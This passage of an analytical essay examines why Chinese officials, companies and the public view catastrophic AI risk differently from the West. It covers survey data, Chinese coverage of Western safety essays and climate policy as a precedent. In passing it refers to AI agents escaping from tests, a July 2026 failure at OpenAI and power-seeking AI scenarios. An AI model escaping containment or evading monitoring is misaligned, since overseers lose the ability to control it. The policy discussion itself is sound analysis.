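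If Qian is right, a robot that ignored its operators should cause more alarm in China than an agent that escaped from a test. None of the seven episodes involved a robot, so they cannot test this. The May guidelines and "AI+" show a strong interest in physical uses, but a government that wanted economic growth would have the same interest.

Differences in vocabulary can also be misleading. Thorbecke cites Qian's argument that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. Someone who searched Chinese papers for "superintelligence" could miss work on machines that improve themselves in a laboratory or factory.

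### Culture and public opinion

Cultural explanations are popular but hard to test. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* contrasts The Terminator and Mission: Impossible with films based on Liu Cixin's fiction, in which science and organised effort save humanity from extinction. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places Chinese AI policy in a longer history of treating science as a means of development and state-building, a history that fits "AI+" well.

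The films support the argument less than they seem to. The Wandering Earth, one of the best-known adaptations, has a space station computer that tries to stop an astronaut from saving the Earth. Culture also changes slowly, so long-standing attitudes can't by themselves explain why official Chinese descriptions of AI risk changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026.

A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG found that 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Vivian Wang reported the figures in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (March 2026). In an excerpt in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), she suggests that the gap in optimism may come from how each country has used AI and how its leaders have talked about it, and may have little to do with national character.

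The survey question does not measure fear of losing control, because a person could worry about extinction and still think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Public opinion also does not explain the governments' decisions in September. If it did, the United States, where the public is more worried, should have been more willing to slow down, but Trump refused as firmly as Beijing did.

Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi had been talking publicly about AI doom for years when Jensen Huang said in September that nobody in China talks about it. His claim, which the Chinese technology site IT Home reported alongside Xu's remark, went much further than the survey.

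Chinese optimism also has limits. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes academics, engineers and commentators who increasingly question the enthusiasm for AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* finds growing "AI anxiety" in Chinese search data, and quotes a line about a worker whose skill is uploaded and whose cubicle is empty. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars, and Sacks says this got the leadership's attention. She also says Chinese courts have sided with people who sued after losing their jobs to AI.

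These worries are mostly about work, so they would not necessarily lead the public to demand protection from runaway AI. Sacks observes more generally that Chinese rules often follow incidents inside China, because the Party has to show some response to public demands to keep its authority. This may explain China's incremental approach better than culture does. The most frightening escapes of 2026 happened at American companies or in foreign tests, so Chinese regulators had no angry victims at home to answer. But China has acted on companion chatbots, where the fear was that users would harm themselves.

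### Chinese company leaders on AGI

The heads of several Chinese companies sound much like their American rivals, which doesn't fit a sharp contrast between the countries. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is pursuing AGI, Zhipu wants its next model to train itself, and Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement a simple idea. Moonshot names AGI and globalisation as its goals, according to Martin Chorzempa in Thompson.

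This is good evidence of ambition but weaker evidence of fear, since a company can want AGI without expecting an uncontrollable superintelligence. Announcing such a goal may also help attract investors and engineers. Thompson notes that China is well behind the United States in computing power and data centres, which limits how quickly anyone there could act on these plans.

Chorzempa's dissent would matter even if only a few companies shared the ambition, because he thinks they expect the Americans to solve alignment first. If he is right, they may be calm because they are relying on the Americans, not because they consider the problem small. Relying on them could go wrong even if they succeed. For instance, the monitoring that OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face attack would not cover the copies of K3 that other people had downloaded.

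The companies' plans are therefore strong evidence against the idea that nobody important in China thinks about AGI, but weaker evidence against Sheehan's claim about political leaders. If Chinese companies come close to building AGI, however, their regulators will have to consider it, whether or not they did at first.

### Chinese readers of Western warnings

Chinese readers have had plenty of opportunity to learn the American arguments. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which predict superintelligent AI within a few years:

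- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which wants an American "Manhattan Project" for AI.
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that countries could deter one another from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which imagines a race between the United States and China.
- Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, which discusses the main dangers and possible defences.

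Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay's content. The last two essays each prompted more than 20 Chinese articles and probably drew over a million readers in total. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. One user compared humanity to people in the back of a car discussing dinner, unaware that the front has already gone over a cliff.

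Chinese writers often left out the politics. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the two countries, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's text but omitted the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat. According to AI Frontiers, individual editors probably made these choices, since the original essays are freely available in China.

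The omissions in January's coverage help explain why Amodei's reception in China changed in September. Chinese readers of that coverage could have seen him mainly as someone worried about powerful AI. When Global Times attacked his next major essay, its account was also selective, but it put his plans for China first.

The study shows that the hypothesis of runaway AI is available to many Chinese readers, as the calculation above assumed, but not that they believe it. A neutral summary may reflect real interest, caution about expressing an opinion, or the usual style of technology news. A million readers is a small audience in China, and state-affiliated outlets gave the essays little attention. The researcher looked specifically for discussion of these four essays, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often Chinese writers ignore the subject.

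The readers may have more influence than their number suggests. AI Frontiers cites Sheehan's research on Chinese regulation, which describes how academics, journalists and company researchers absorb foreign debates and pass them on to regulators. This could be how a scenario of power-seeking AI reached an official framework in 2024, before there was much evidence for it. Sheehan's two observations are compatible if some of the specialists who advise China's leaders start from superintelligence, even though the leaders themselves do not.

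### Climate change as a precedent

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China could come to take the largest AI risks seriously without expecting superintelligence soon. His *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) compares AI with climate change, which Chinese leaders accepted as a real problem long before they made it a priority.

China helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 but resisted binding limits on its emissions. It needed energy for growth, and peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%. In 2007, President Hu Jintao said rich countries should cut emissions first, because development was the priority for poorer ones. Some Chinese commentators suspected a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back. Global Times made a very similar accusation against Amodei.

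Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China, and in 2006 they reported that it already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. Then clean technology became a core part of the Five-Year Plan that began in 2011, and the public talk of a conspiracy stopped, possibly with some help from censors. Chan argues that the leaders' concern is genuine because China has also tried to move away from its abundant coal and to cut emissions from steel and cement, which energy security alone would not have required.

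The comparison helps explain how China can sign international statements about catastrophic risk, publish its own warnings and still refuse to slow down. It also suggests that Chinese policy might change if Chinese institutions gathered evidence of harm to China and the remedy served the country's plans. Framework 3.0 and the September report on advanced AI could be early steps, but both draw partly on foreign work and incidents. A Chinese study of how agents might damage China's ports, hospitals and banks would be closer to the 2006 assessment.

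The parallel with climate change is weakest when it comes to the remedy. Clean energy gave China new industries and less dependence on imported oil, so reducing emissions could also make it richer and safer. Slowing AI would offer no such reward. China might profit from selling secure agents or tools for monitoring them, and could accept such safety measures much sooner than limits on capability.

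Evidence is another difficulty. Scientists could measure droughts and falling harvests, and they got more data every year. Researchers studying loss of control over very capable AI have small incidents and laboratory tests, and they disagree about what these imply for larger systems. Someone who initially puts the risk at 2% may reasonably want more evidence, but the incident that settles the question could be the one that does the damage.

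China's change in climate policy also took about two decades, and its emissions kept rising for years afterwards. Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right about the timing, China and the United States would both have to change their positions much faster than China did on climate.

Semafor suggests that Xi could change course quickly on AI if society became restless, as he did when he abandoned the "zero-COVID" policy after urban residents protested. But that reversal removed restrictions people hated, whereas public anger about AI has so far been about jobs. That anger could lead to rules that protect workers such as taxi drivers without addressing agents in a test environment.

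Chan's argument about coal suggests that a real change would show in burdens China accepts only because of the danger. Political censorship and domestic chips would not count, because they serve other purposes. A better sign may come from the mandatory national standard for agent safety that China is drafting, according to Reuters. If it required companies to contain and monitor agents during internal tests, before public release, Chinese developers would be taking on a burden to guard against the kind of failure that OpenAI had in July.
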